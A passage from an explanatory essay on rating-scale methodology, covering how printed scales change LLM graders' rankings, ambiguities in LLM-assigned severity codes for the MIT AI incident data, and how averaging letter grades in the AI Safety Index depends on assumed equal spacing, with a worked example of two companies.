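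The ratings moved almost as much when the prompt included a rubric with detailed criteria as when it didn't, with differences of no more than 0.007 on either measure. More reasoning produced small improvements in the three open models that Jo and colleagues tested for this.

Recoding the ratings afterwards can't reproduce these effects, because it changes the value of a whole category at once, so two texts that both received a 3 stay equal. A new printed scale can separate them, or move one past a text that used to rank higher. The cut-off shares then change too, so a comparison may show dominance with one printed scale but not with another, even if the grader is the same.

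This matters for incident data because an LLM assigned the MIT severity ratings. Mylius (2025) introduced the tool as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Severity, like toxicity, runs from none to a lot, and the bottom of the MIT scale is ambiguous. MIT describes the scale as starting at 1, for negligible harm, but the data that Giudici and colleagues used also contain zeros, which they treat as no recorded harm in part of their analysis. An incident with no environmental effect could plausibly receive a 0 or a 1.

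Jo and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their main analysis with at least one other scale, and to use scales without negative numbers for qualities that have no opposite. For incident data, an analyst could have the same LLM re-rate a sample of incidents from 0 to 10, with 0 explicitly defined as no harm. If one kind of harm still ranked first at every cut-off, that result would be much more reliable than one that had held only when the codes were changed.

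### Averaging letter grades

Letter grades for AI companies raise the same spacing problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index that gives companies letter grades in several areas of safety. The usual US method of averaging letter grades converts A, B, C, D and F to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which spaces them equally.

Suppose two companies, V and W, receive these grades in six areas:

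| Company | A | B | C | D | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.83 |

V has a higher average than W. Compared with W, it has two fewer areas graded D or higher and two fewer graded C or higher, but three more graded B or higher and two more graded A. W would have the higher average if the steps from F to D and from D to C were each worth more than 1.25 times each of the steps from C to B and from B to A.

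There is a good argument for making the lower steps larger. If a serious failure in one area can cause a disaster however well a company does elsewhere, raising an F to a D prevents more harm than raising a B to an A. Someone who wants to reward companies for developing better safety methods might make the upper steps larger instead. The same grades can therefore produce different rankings for different purposes.

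If one company's grade is at least as high as another's in every area, neither the spacing between grades nor the weights given to areas can change which company ranks higher. Readers can check this from a table of grades, unless the publisher has averaged several reviewers' grades within each area. Those averages depend on treating the grades as equally spaced, so readers would need each reviewer's grades for a full check.
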